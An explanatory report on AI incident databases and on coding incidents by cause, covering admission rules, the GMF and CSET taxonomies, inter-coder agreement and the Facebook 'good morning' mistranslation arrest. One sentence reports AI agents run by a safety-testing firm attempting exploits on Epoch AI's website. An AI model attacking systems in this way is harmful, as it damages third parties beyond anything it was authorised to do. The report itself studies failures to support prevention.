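# Coding AI incidents and risks by cause

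## What AI incident databases record and what coding a cause requires

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice, and a law firm citing nonexistent cases in a motion. Since about 2019, a handful of organisations have collected such incidents in public databases. Researchers have then labelled incidents from these databases, or risk entries (published descriptions of harms that may never have happened), with one or more causes each. This is called causal coding, and the codebook is the written list of labels and the rules for applying them.

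Knowing why a failure happened helps in choosing a remedy. Some failures happen because nobody yet knows a workable way to prevent them. These capability gaps call for research. Process failures happen when a workable measure was available but the responsible party skipped it or carried it out badly. More research will do little to prevent these, but inspection, training or liability might. Whether anyone can use a database to tell the two apart depends first on what it records.

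### The three main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its records start as submissions from the public, and human editors decide which to admit. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors had read an article about an incident and sent it in. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. In a near harm, events could easily have led to harm, but something outside the system prevented it. Mengesha and colleagues put the database at 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By mid-November, incident numbers had reached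 1828, which is higher than the true total because editors retire duplicates.

Charlie Pownall founded the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) in 2019 and manages it from the United Kingdom with private funding. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023), contributors find cases through news alerts, newsletters and a public form. A case needs coverage in trusted mainstream media such as Reuters, and the managing editor approves each entry. Besides incidents, the repository has categories for systems, datasets and "issues", which are public concerns without a known event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the repository's current definition of an incident as something sudden that comes to public notice as a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption,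 and that has done harm or might do so. The repository had almost 1,200 entries of all kinds in November 2023.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, whose expert group on AI incidents develops it. Here software does nearly all the work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, then write a summary and assign details such as the type of harm from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify what the articles claim. Its definition of an incident covers the development, use or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly,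 to one of several harms:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In mid-2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. By early December it listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards combined, including an item about warnings of a global asset collapse. AIID editors would normally reject that item because their guide generally excludes forecasts that aren't tied to an event.

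### Allegations, missing facts and the edges of an incident

Atherton and McGregor's governing principle is that the AIID holds publicly documented allegations and its editors do not rule on every factual claim. An editor therefore writes "reportedly" or "allegedly" about an accusation or a pending lawsuit, and keeps the hedge after a settlement without an admission. Once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, the editor states it directly. To decide whether to admit a case, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If it would not, the system counts as "implicated", which leaves open whether the system was solely responsible, whether the developer broke the law and whether anything was technically defective.

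An editor's summary is about 500 characters long, and Atherton and McGregor want it to leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish. Anyone coding causes therefore depends on the attached reports, which may contain very little information. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit a stone wall. The AIID's report for this incident is the city's notice, which lists the cause as unknown and under investigation. In another recent entry, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm attempted exploits on the website of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch did not name the models or their developers in its account because it had not verified which ones were involved.

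Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. A system's configuration may be unavailable because the company knows it but the editor does not. Other facts are unattainable because even the company lacks them. Its logs may not have recorded what mattered, or someone may have destroyed them, and a legal duty to report would not recover the information. Paeth and colleagues also count causation as unattainable, because it depends on whether the harm would have occurred without the system, which nobody observed. They point out that aviation and cybersecurity still run useful reporting systems under similar uncertainty.

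Editors also have to decide how much one entry should cover. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decision process, and hard to say when the harm stopped, since many children went into foster care. Editors could file one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. Under the current guide's working rules, a later article, lawsuit or recall about the same event joins the existing entry. A distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm may become a "variant" of it. A coordinated campaign and one episode within it can each have an entry, so the same conduct can legitimately appear twice.

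These choices greatly affect the counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in 2025 in which conversational AI encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. The AIM returned 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed general trend stories and merged duplicates. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage tends to appear as a new event. The AIID returned 12 matches, but a few of these described a pattern across many users, and a language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. The share of incidents attributed to a technical cause therefore depends on what the editors chose to count as one incident.

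### Why shares of entries are not frequencies

Press-based records cannot give the true frequencies of harms or of their causes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines people's readiness to report, the amount of AI in use and the rate of harm per use. An incident also becomes an entry only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI's part in it, keeps a record and tells somebody, and the database then picks up the report. Sudden, strange and English-language events get through these steps easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes probably does not.

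Editors' curiosity also affects what gets recorded. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that a cluster of entries from Kosovo in mid-2026 came from noticing manipulated election videos there and working backwards through the local press. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration's database, which the AI Incident Database team cites as a comparison, draws on flight logs and expert investigations.

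The AIID's admission rules also distort causal coding. An invented legal citation normally becomes an incident only when it reaches a court filing or another document with consequences, so one that a lawyer catches in a private draft is left out. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down is usually left out too, because the built-in safeguard worked. These rules are reasonable for a collection of harms, but they exclude most cases in which a preventive measure succeeded. The entries therefore can't be used to estimate how often such measures work. If a coder finds a missed check in every legal-filing case, that is partly a result of the admission rules.

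### From harm to cause

A cause is what brought about the harm somebody suffered. In one AI Incident Database (AIID) entry, police in Florida reportedly arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The arrest is the harm, the false match is one cause, and the officers' decision to act on it would be another. There are several competing taxonomies for labelling harms and causes (the AIID's *List of taxonomies* has three), and Sidhu and colleagues separate those that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify the harm it did. A label such as "discrimination" or "privacy" usually describes the harm and gives little indication of what anyone should have done differently.

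An incident can also have a chain of causes. The proximate cause is the last event that led directly to the harm, and a root cause is an earlier condition that made that event possible. In Toyooka, the proximate cause was the swerve to the left. The root cause might have been a sensor error, a planning rule that left too little margin, or a decision to run the bus on a road too narrow for it. News reports are much better sources for proximate causes than for root causes, because witnesses can see proximate causes.

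The third distinction, between a performance failure and a capability gap, matters most for what follows. A performance failure means only that the system did its task wrongly. Whether there was a capability gap depends on what people knew how to do at the time. In March 2026 a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass. This was a performance failure, but that isn't enough to code the cause as "capability". If the company had known for a year that its robots missed glass, it could have routed them around glass shelters, or added a sensor if a suitable one existed. The crash would then have been a process failure, even though the robot could not detect glass.

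### Three questions for each failure

Three questions bring this out:

1. What failed, and did that failure produce the harm?
2. Did anyone know of a workable preventive measure at that date?
3. Did the responsible party apply it?

| Did the failure produce the harm? | Workable measure known at the time? | Measure applied? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | Capability gap |
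| Yes | Yes, and available | No, or badly | Process failure |
| Yes, for each of two failures | No for one, yes for the other | No, or badly, where known | Both |
| Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No verdict |
| Yes | Yes | Unknown | No verdict |
| No, or unknown | Any answer | Any answer | No verdict |

As an example of the "both" row, suppose nobody had known that the Chicago robot could not detect a certain kind of glass, and no test then in use would have revealed it. Suppose also that a remote operator saw the robot behaving oddly before the crash and ignored a written instruction to stop it. The missed glass is a capability gap, the ignored instruction is a process failure, and both contributed to the crash. If a codebook allowed only one cause per incident, the coder would have to omit one of them.

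Sometimes nothing in the AI system failed. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 victims. If the software changed voices as its makers intended, there was no performance failure. The coder can still ask whether a safeguard failed somewhere else, such as at a dating app or a bank, and then ask the same three questions about that failure.

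Most of the difficulty is in deciding which preventive measures count as "workable". A sensible definition covers any step that people could actually have taken at the time and that would have prevented the failure while leaving the system some use. This includes human checks, tighter permissions, and keeping the system away from a task at which it was known to fail, but not abandoning the technology. If never building the system counted, a preventive measure would always have been known, and no failure could be coded as a capability gap. Counting only repairs to the model would make nearly every model error a capability gap, however easily a person could have caught it. A fix that one company had found and kept secret is harder to classify because it was known but not available to anyone else, so it is fair to record no verdict in that case.

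The failure may also have occurred even though the responsible party applied a known measure properly. The coder then has to go back to the second question and look for a different measure, one that would have prevented the failure.

The two verdicts require different amounts of evidence. A single dated document, such as an earlier warning that describes a working fix, can establish that a measure was known. Establishing that none was known requires a proper search, and a newspaper article that mentions no measure does not show that anyone searched for one. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors about hindsight bias, the habit of treating a later recall or verdict as proof that the risk was obvious at the time, and ask them to separate what was known at each stage. They also caution that a product can change substantially while keeping the same name, so a safeguard in the 2026 version of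 a chatbot does not prove that the 2022 version could have had it. The city's notice about the Toyooka bus answers part of the first question and neither of the others. The right result in that case is to give no verdict, which coders working from press reports should expect to do often.

### Checking whether coders agree

If a label depends on judgement, one wants to know whether a second person would have chosen the same one. The raw percentage of matching labels is a poor guide, because two people who both favour a common label will match often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

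κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

If two coders each label 90 of the same 100 incidents "technical" and 10 "organisational", they can agree on 80 incidents and still do slightly worse than chance. Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both choose "technical" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both choose "organisational" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. With these totals, all 80 matches must be on "technical", so the coders did not agree on a single organisational incident. Despite the 80% agreement, their labels would not be a reliable basis for studying organisational causes.

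If each coder had instead used each label 50 times, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was, and readers learn little from percentage agreement alone when some causes are much more common than others.

Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators of AIID incidents but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience to the same text. Kappa measures only agreement between coders, so it can be high even when careful coders choose the wrong cause because they read the same mistaken article.

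## Inferring technical causes from news reports: the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

When news reports leave out the technical cause of a failure, an expert can still make an informed guess. Someone who has built translation software knows what usually goes wrong with it, and can apply that knowledge to an article that mentions only a bad translation. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and a written procedure for making such guesses. "Open source" in the title refers to public reporting, not open code. Pittaras and McGregor, who both worked at the Responsible AI Collaborative, tried the procedure on incidents from the AIID.

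### Labels, confidence marks and evidence

GMF has three linked sets of labels:

- **Goals** describe what the system was for, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition".
- **Methods and technologies** describe how its makers built it. One example is "Collaborative Filtering", which means recommending things that similar users liked.
- **Failure causes** are technical reasons for the bad behaviour. In "Concept Drift", for instance, the world changes after training and the patterns that the model learned go out of date.

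An incident can have several labels from each set. The labels are deliberately broad ("Clustering" instead of a particular clustering algorithm), and each has a short name and a description of up to about 30 words. Pittaras and McGregor have annotators create a new label when an incident needs one, instead of starting from a fixed list.

The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential", links it to passages in the news reports, and can add a comment explaining the choice. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure cause "almost certainly" contributed to the failure, and a potential one "probably" did. The marks therefore record the annotator's confidence. An annotator who is nearly sure of an inferred cause can mark it as known even if no company or investigator has confirmed it. Readers have to check the passages and comments to separate reported facts from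 inferences.

### From the goal to the failure cause

The workflow for a new incident has six steps:

1. Read the reports on the incident (I) and label the system's goal (G).
2. Search the AIID for earlier incidents with the same goal (H), and note which methods annotators assigned to them (M_H).
3. Gather what specialists know (T) about the new incident and the similar ones.
4. Choose the likely methods (M) in the light of I, G, M_H and T.
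5. Search again, this time for incidents with the same methods, and update H.
6. Choose the likely failure causes (F), using I, G and M together with specialist knowledge and the failure causes that annotators assigned to the similar incidents (F_H).

Pittaras and McGregor write the fourth step as M | I, G, M_H, T. The vertical bar means "given" in probability theory, but here the annotator combines the evidence by judgement, without a formula. The annotations become less certain from goals to methods to failure causes. According to the paper, outsiders nearly always know a system's goal, can find out its methods in many cases, and need expert analysis to identify the cause of failure. The last step also depends on the earlier ones, so an annotator who picks the wrong method in step 4 will then compare the incident with the wrong cases.

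### Incident 72: "good morning" becomes "attack them"

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photograph on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer. The caption was an Arabic word, *yusbihuhum*, a way of wishing people good morning. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Several civilians complained to the Israeli police, who took the post seriously because attackers had used bulldozers before, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"* (2017). The police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. Reportedly, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. They released him several hours later, when they realised the mistake.

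The Verge's *Facebook apologizes after wrong translation sees Palestinian man arrested* (2017) quotes Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at Facebook, who said that the company's translation systems had "made an error". Ayan did not explain the cause, and Facebook was still investigating.

Pittaras and McGregor use this case as their worked example. The goal, "Translation", is obvious from the reports. Searching for it brings up two similar incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a popular Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Specialists then contribute what they know about how translation models work and where they tend to fail, including bias and the shortage of training text in some languages. The example ends with five labels, which rest on very different evidence:

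| Label | Set | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Goal | Press reports of an automatic translation |
| Neural Network | Method | Facebook's announcement in August 2017 that it had moved to neural translation |
| Distributional Learning (learning a word's meaning from the words around it) | Method | Inference from how such systems generally work |
| Distributional Bias (a skew in the training data that the model picks up) | Failure cause | Inference from similar incidents and general knowledge |
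| Limited Training Data | Failure cause | Inference; the reports add only that Arabic's many dialects are hard for translation software |

The reports directly support the goal and one of the methods, but neither of the failure causes. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 72*, the annotator's comment begins with "Presumably" and suggests that the training data did not cover the man's dialect well enough. Readers could easily mistake this for a known cause because it appears under the known goal of translation, but the annotator was sure only that the system was meant to translate.

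In the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, readers who knew Arabic suggested other plausible explanations, though none came from Facebook. One pointed out that the word is more common in everyday speech than in formal Arabic, so the software might rarely have encountered it. Others thought the software had confused it with a similar-looking word for "slaughter" or "hurt". These explanations could both be right, since translation software of the time sometimes swapped letters in unfamiliar words. Another reader suggested that the software had chosen an obscure dictionary sense, "to attack by morning". Someone also proposed that Facebook translated from Arabic to Hebrew through English and lost the context.

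"Limited Training Data" is one of several reasonable guesses about the cause, and the remedy depends on which is correct. More dialect data would help if the word was missing from the training text, but might do little about an error that arose from translating through English.

### Two failures and one verdict

The three questions from the previous section have different answers for the translation and the arrest. The translation plainly failed, and the harm followed from it. It is much less clear whether anyone knew of a workable way to prevent the error. Quartz found that Google Translate also mistranslated the word, as "become them". This is weak evidence that the word was hard for the technology of the day, because both companies could have neglected an available fix.

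Facebook knew about the general difficulty. Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017) quotes remarks that Ayan made when the company announced its new system that August, about how much informal language and slang its users wrote. These remarks don't show that Facebook knew how to solve the problem, but it may at least have been able to withhold translations it knew to be bad. A Language Log commenter recalled that it had translated a Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" for months and then stopped translating the phrase at all. But no report shows that Facebook knew about this mistranslation before the arrest, so the translation should get no verdict.

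The police are a simpler case. Asking an Arabic speaker to read the post was an obvious precaution that would very probably have exposed the error. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* repeats a report from the newspaper Haaretz that, according to Arabic speakers, any of them could have seen the mismatch. If the reports are accurate and the police had an Arabic speaker they could ask, this was a process failure.

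None of the five GMF labels covers the skipped check that several newspapers reported in incident 72. The failure causes in GMF are faults in the AI system, but the most clearly preventable cause here was a decision by the people who used its output. A tally of the incident's labels would include two technical causes, both inferred, and omit that decision.

### The first 41 incidents and the labels since

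Pittaras and McGregor's first batch covered 41 incidents, or 12.40% of the database at that time. The annotators were PhD-level researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety. On average, they gave each incident 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of all labels as known and 51.32% as potential.

This nearly even split includes the goals, so it probably makes the causes look better established than they were. The averages imply roughly 300 labels, about 50 of them goals. If the annotators marked every goal as known, which is close to what the paper suggests, only about 39% of the remaining labels were known. The published figures do not separate methods from failure causes, but the share for failure causes may well have been even lower.

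Annotators took about three to five minutes per incident when suitable labels already existed, and 20 to 30 minutes when they also had to create new ones. Pittaras and McGregor expected annotation to speed up as the list of labels grew, and were preparing to annotate the whole database. Paeth and colleagues, who include Pittaras and McGregor, report that 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels by September 2024.

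In July 2026 the GMF page listed these as the most common failure causes:

| Known failure cause | Incidents | Potential failure cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
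| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

A 2025 French version of the AI Incident Database page has the same numbers, so the coding seems to have stopped or nearly stopped. If the total is still around 188, GMF covers about 13% of the 1,460 incidents in the database in mid-2026, much the same share as in the first batch. Labour alone is unlikely to explain the low coverage, because one annotator spending three to five minutes on each incident could label all 1,460 in roughly 73 to 122 hours. Newer kinds of incident would take longer because they would need new labels.

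The coded incidents also represent recent AI poorly. Their most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). Sidhu and colleagues warn that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. GMF's open list avoids this only if someone keeps adding to it. The count of 68 incidents with "Generalization Failure" therefore reflects which incidents the annotators reached before the coding slowed down, and is weak evidence of how often AI systems fail this way today.

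### How a wrong label can spread

In this workflow, annotators use earlier labels as evidence for new ones. Suppose an annotator wrongly labels a translation incident "Distributional Bias". The next annotator finds that incident in a search and, with little other evidence, chooses the same label. A third annotator finds both incidents and does the same. The database now has three incidents with the same apparent cause because of one mistaken judgement.

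Something like this could have happened with incident 72. "Distributional Bias" is a natural label for the gender stereotypes in Google Translate, since the software was probably repeating associations in its training text. The label fits a mistranslated greeting less obviously. It may still be right, for example if the training data leaned heavily towards formal Arabic, but the reports of the arrest give no evidence for it.

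As a safeguard, Pittaras and McGregor make the uncertainty explicit. Annotators mark their confidence, quote their evidence and explain their reasoning, so others can check a label and later upgrade, downgrade or correct it. This is an advantage over a bare list of causes, because anyone who distrusts the inferences can leave out the potential labels. A reader of incident 72, for example, can see the word "Presumably" and decide how much weight to give the inference.

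The safeguard has gaps. GMF has no separate field for the earlier incidents that influenced a label, so readers learn about them only if the annotator mentions them in a comment. A quoted passage can also be accurate without supporting the cause. For example, Arabic does have many dialects, but that doesn't establish what was in Facebook's training data. A stricter workflow might accept a past label as a precedent only if an investigation or the company itself had confirmed the cause. This would break the loop but leave annotators with very few precedents. As *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, several critics of the AIID have argued that media reports generally lack the technical detail needed to learn from implementation failures.

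Expert knowledge cannot fully make up for technical details missing from news reports. A specialist knows what often goes wrong with translation systems, which is useful to an engineer planning a new one, because the engineer can test for each likely cause. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the AIID, gives the example of a risk officer at a social network who searches the database for "translate" before launching a translation feature and finds incident 72. But if experts counting causes assign the usual one whenever the reports don't give one, the totals will largely reproduce what experts already believed.

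Agreement between annotators would not prove that the labels are correct either. Pittaras and McGregor give no kappa or similar statistic for the first batch. They regard high disagreement as a sign that the system and its failure are opaque, which is sometimes true, but annotators also disagree when the definition of a label is vague. They also planned to show new annotators the labels others had already assigned, to encourage them to consider other points of view. This would probably raise agreement even if nobody had learned anything new about the incident.

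### Causes outside the system

Even a correct technical label leaves the second and third questions open. "Limited Dataset" could apply in any of these situations:

- No suitable data existed, and nobody knew another way to prevent the error.
- Suitable data existed, but the developer did not obtain it.
- The developer knew that the data was thin and released the system without testing it on the missing cases.

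The first is a capability gap and the other two are probably process failures, but the annotator would give all three the same label. "Generalization Failure" is even less informative. It describes only a performance failure, roughly that the system did badly on inputs unlike its training examples. "Lack of Transparency" is a little closer to a cause. Pittaras and McGregor mention cases in which developers could not diagnose or fix a bias because the model was too opaque. The opacity helps explain why the bias persisted, but a coder would still need to know whether the developers had other ways of finding it.

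Paeth and colleagues also acknowledge that a long-running incident may involve several versions of a system, each with its own methods and faults, so one set of labels may not fit the whole period. They add that the AIID includes harms without any technical failing, such as malicious deepfakes, and suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to these. That is sensible, but it means the coded incidents are partly selected for having a technical failure, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of all AI incidents have technical causes.

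Pittaras and McGregor wrote that incidents usually have several kinds of cause and that safe systems depend on organisational processes as well as design. They planned to add the perspectives of specialists in philosophy, ethics, AI governance and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). There is no public sign that they did. In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that how to identify non-technical causes was still under discussion. The AI Incident Database now describes GMF as a taxonomy of "technological and process factors", but in July 2026 the taxonomy's fields still covered only goals, technologies and technical failures, along with supporting passages and comments.

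Adding process failures would also raise an editorial problem, because under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), categories in new taxonomies should describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". A label such as "negligent testing" would break this rule. A more neutral label, such as "available check not used", might be acceptable, and it would fit the police's conduct in incident 72. The annotator would then have to show that the check was available at the time, but newspapers reported this for very few of the translation system's own possible safeguards.

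## CSET's coding of harms and of the mechanisms behind them

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, began coding AIID incidents before the GMF taxonomy appeared. Its first taxonomy had a field for causes, but the second edition dropped it and dealt mainly with harm. In 2025 a researcher who had worked on the second edition returned to causes and sorted incidents by six "mechanisms of harm".

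### The causal field in the first taxonomy

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET developed the first taxonomy with several colleagues, and a changing group of Georgetown students filled it in. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, announced that they had applied it to every incident then in the database. One field was called "Causative factors within AI system", and coders could choose more than one label for it. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page has these counts for 100 incidents:

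| Label | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
| Assurance | Nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it was running | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | No definition | 22 |

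The counts add up to 118, so at least 18 labels went to incidents that already had one.

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, explain the same three types of failure for policymakers, but they define specification failures more narrowly than the codebook does, as cases where the system pursues a goal subtly different from the intended one. For example, a social media algorithm told to maximise engagement promotes conspiracy theories because many users find them engaging. The codebook requires only that the behaviour did not match somebody's intentions, which is true of nearly every malfunction. This may partly explain why "Specification" was the most common cause.

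Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical phone app that detects skin cancer. Its developer trained and field-tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, and it often misses cancers on dark skin. They present this as a robustness failure. Under the codebook's wording it would also fit "Specification", since the developer presumably wanted the app to work for all its users. Neither label covers the inadequate field tests, which were a process failure if the developer could have recruited testers with darker skin. Arnold and Toner acknowledge that sometimes "obvious fixes go unmade", but none of their three labels identifies this kind of failure. "Assurance" comes closest, because a system may be impossible to stop if nobody installed a stop control, but the label would apply equally to a system that nobody knew how to control.

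Unlike GMF annotators, the students also could not mark a cause as merely probable. Their one alternative to a firm label was "Unknown/unclear". They used it for only 22 incidents, although they relied on the kind of public reporting that did not explain Facebook's translation error.

A separate field recorded intent. The coders classified 72 incidents as accidents, four as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. "Accident" meant that the harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. A developer who skipped an obvious test may be as surprised by the result as one who tested thoroughly, so many of these accidents could have been process failures.

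In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared the AIID, which then used this taxonomy, with the AIAAIC repository and a third database. They warned that incident taxonomies often rely too heavily on observable characteristics, which makes it hard to find the underlying factors. Finding those factors might require information that news reports rarely include, such as a system's inputs and outputs, its training and testing data, or a log of when its developers retrained it.

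CSET dropped the causal field from its second edition and did not add an equivalent. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists all of that edition's fields. The closest are a question about whether someone built or deployed the system to do harm, several boxes for notes, and a field for abnormal operating conditions, which annotators usually left blank.

### Harm that occurred and harm that might

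In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out the framework behind the second edition, which they developed after about a year of annotating incidents. The framework divides harm into two broad types. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, discrimination or a violation of privacy, cannot usually be observed directly, even if its consequences can.

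The framework also separates harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, from harm issues, in which it did not occur but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

- If the car hits a pedestrian, there is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, there is a near miss.
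- If nobody is near the junction, there is a harm issue without imminent danger.

The technical fault is identical in all three cases. The label depends on who happened to be crossing the road.

CSET's version for the AIID used these levels only for tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase found that the line between actual and potential intangible harm was too unclear, and that reports often gave too little detail to separate the two. They recorded three kinds of intangible harm of special interest: detrimental content such as misinformation, different treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race, and harm to rights or democratic norms.

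### The chain of harm

The framework counts an incident as an AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity that experienced a harm event or issue, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently, but the system need not be the only cause.

Hoffmann and Frase exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because the train's AI functions had no part in it. The train hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The exclusion is sensible for a study of AI harm, but it leaves out an unusually clear process failure. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late.

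The annotators applied a slightly weaker test than the framework's. Their codebook calls for a "yes" if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, whereas the framework's wording is "would not". They could also answer "maybe" if the link was unclear.

A "yes" means that the AI system contributed to the harm, but not that anything failed, so it answers only part of the first question from the opening section (what failed, and did it produce the harm?). Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave undefined how the AI must be involved, because people can use a working system to do harm or make mistakes in operating it, and a system can harm people even when everyone uses it as intended. This is a good reason not to force every incident into a list of technical failures, and may be why CSET dropped the causal field.

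The chain also starts too late to capture many process failures. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, defines it as the series of events between the system's deployment and the harmful outcome. It therefore excludes failures before deployment, such as a test that the developer skipped or an engineer's warning that managers ignored.

CSET's definition of AI harm excludes a larger share of incidents in some sectors than in others. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of the 16 law enforcement incidents meet the definition, but only 6 of the 15 in education do. Anyone counting causes would therefore get a different mix from all the coded incidents than from CSET's AI harms alone. An incident must have all four elements to meet the definition, and the charts do not show which elements the excluded incidents lacked.

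### Two annotators per incident

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database has published annotators' work as separate taxonomies, including one for Annotator 1 and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. This unusual openness lets outsiders compare how different people coded the same incident.

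Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor the AIID's pages on the taxonomy give a kappa or any other agreement statistic. Someone could calculate one from the separate tables, but it might be too high if annotators changed their answers during the review. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience for the fans, while others might see emotional distress for the fans or the referee.

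*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a later study of 1,331 incidents involving children, offers a rough comparison. Its coders checked their agreement on harms and failure modes in a random sample of 150 incidents. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can also handle missing labels. Before they discussed their differences, agreement was acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for failure modes. The codebook was different from CSET's, so the result doesn't directly apply to CSET's coding, but it fits the expectation that coders agree more easily on what happened to a victim than on why.

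Sources differ on how many incidents CSET coded. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET classifications in September 2024, and Hoffmann gives more than 200. CSET (2023), in online documentation that it later updated, gives "nearly 300" for the period from June 2022 to June 2024, when it stopped coding. The larger figure may include annotations that CSET never published. Three hundred would be about a fifth of the 1,460 incidents in the database in mid-2026. According to Paeth and colleagues, the framework was meant more to illustrate what annotators could do than to solve the AIID's annotation problems. Ten of the framework's categories are still used as the basis of a severity scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*.

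### What a harm label leaves open

CSET's charts show 37 AI harms in which people were treated differently because of race. This category identifies who was harmed and on what basis, but not the cause, which might have been unrepresentative training data, a developer who never compared error rates between groups, or a police force that ignored the supplier's instructions. These causes call for different remedies, but all three incidents would get the same label. Sidhu and colleagues accordingly group CSET's taxonomy with those that classify harm.

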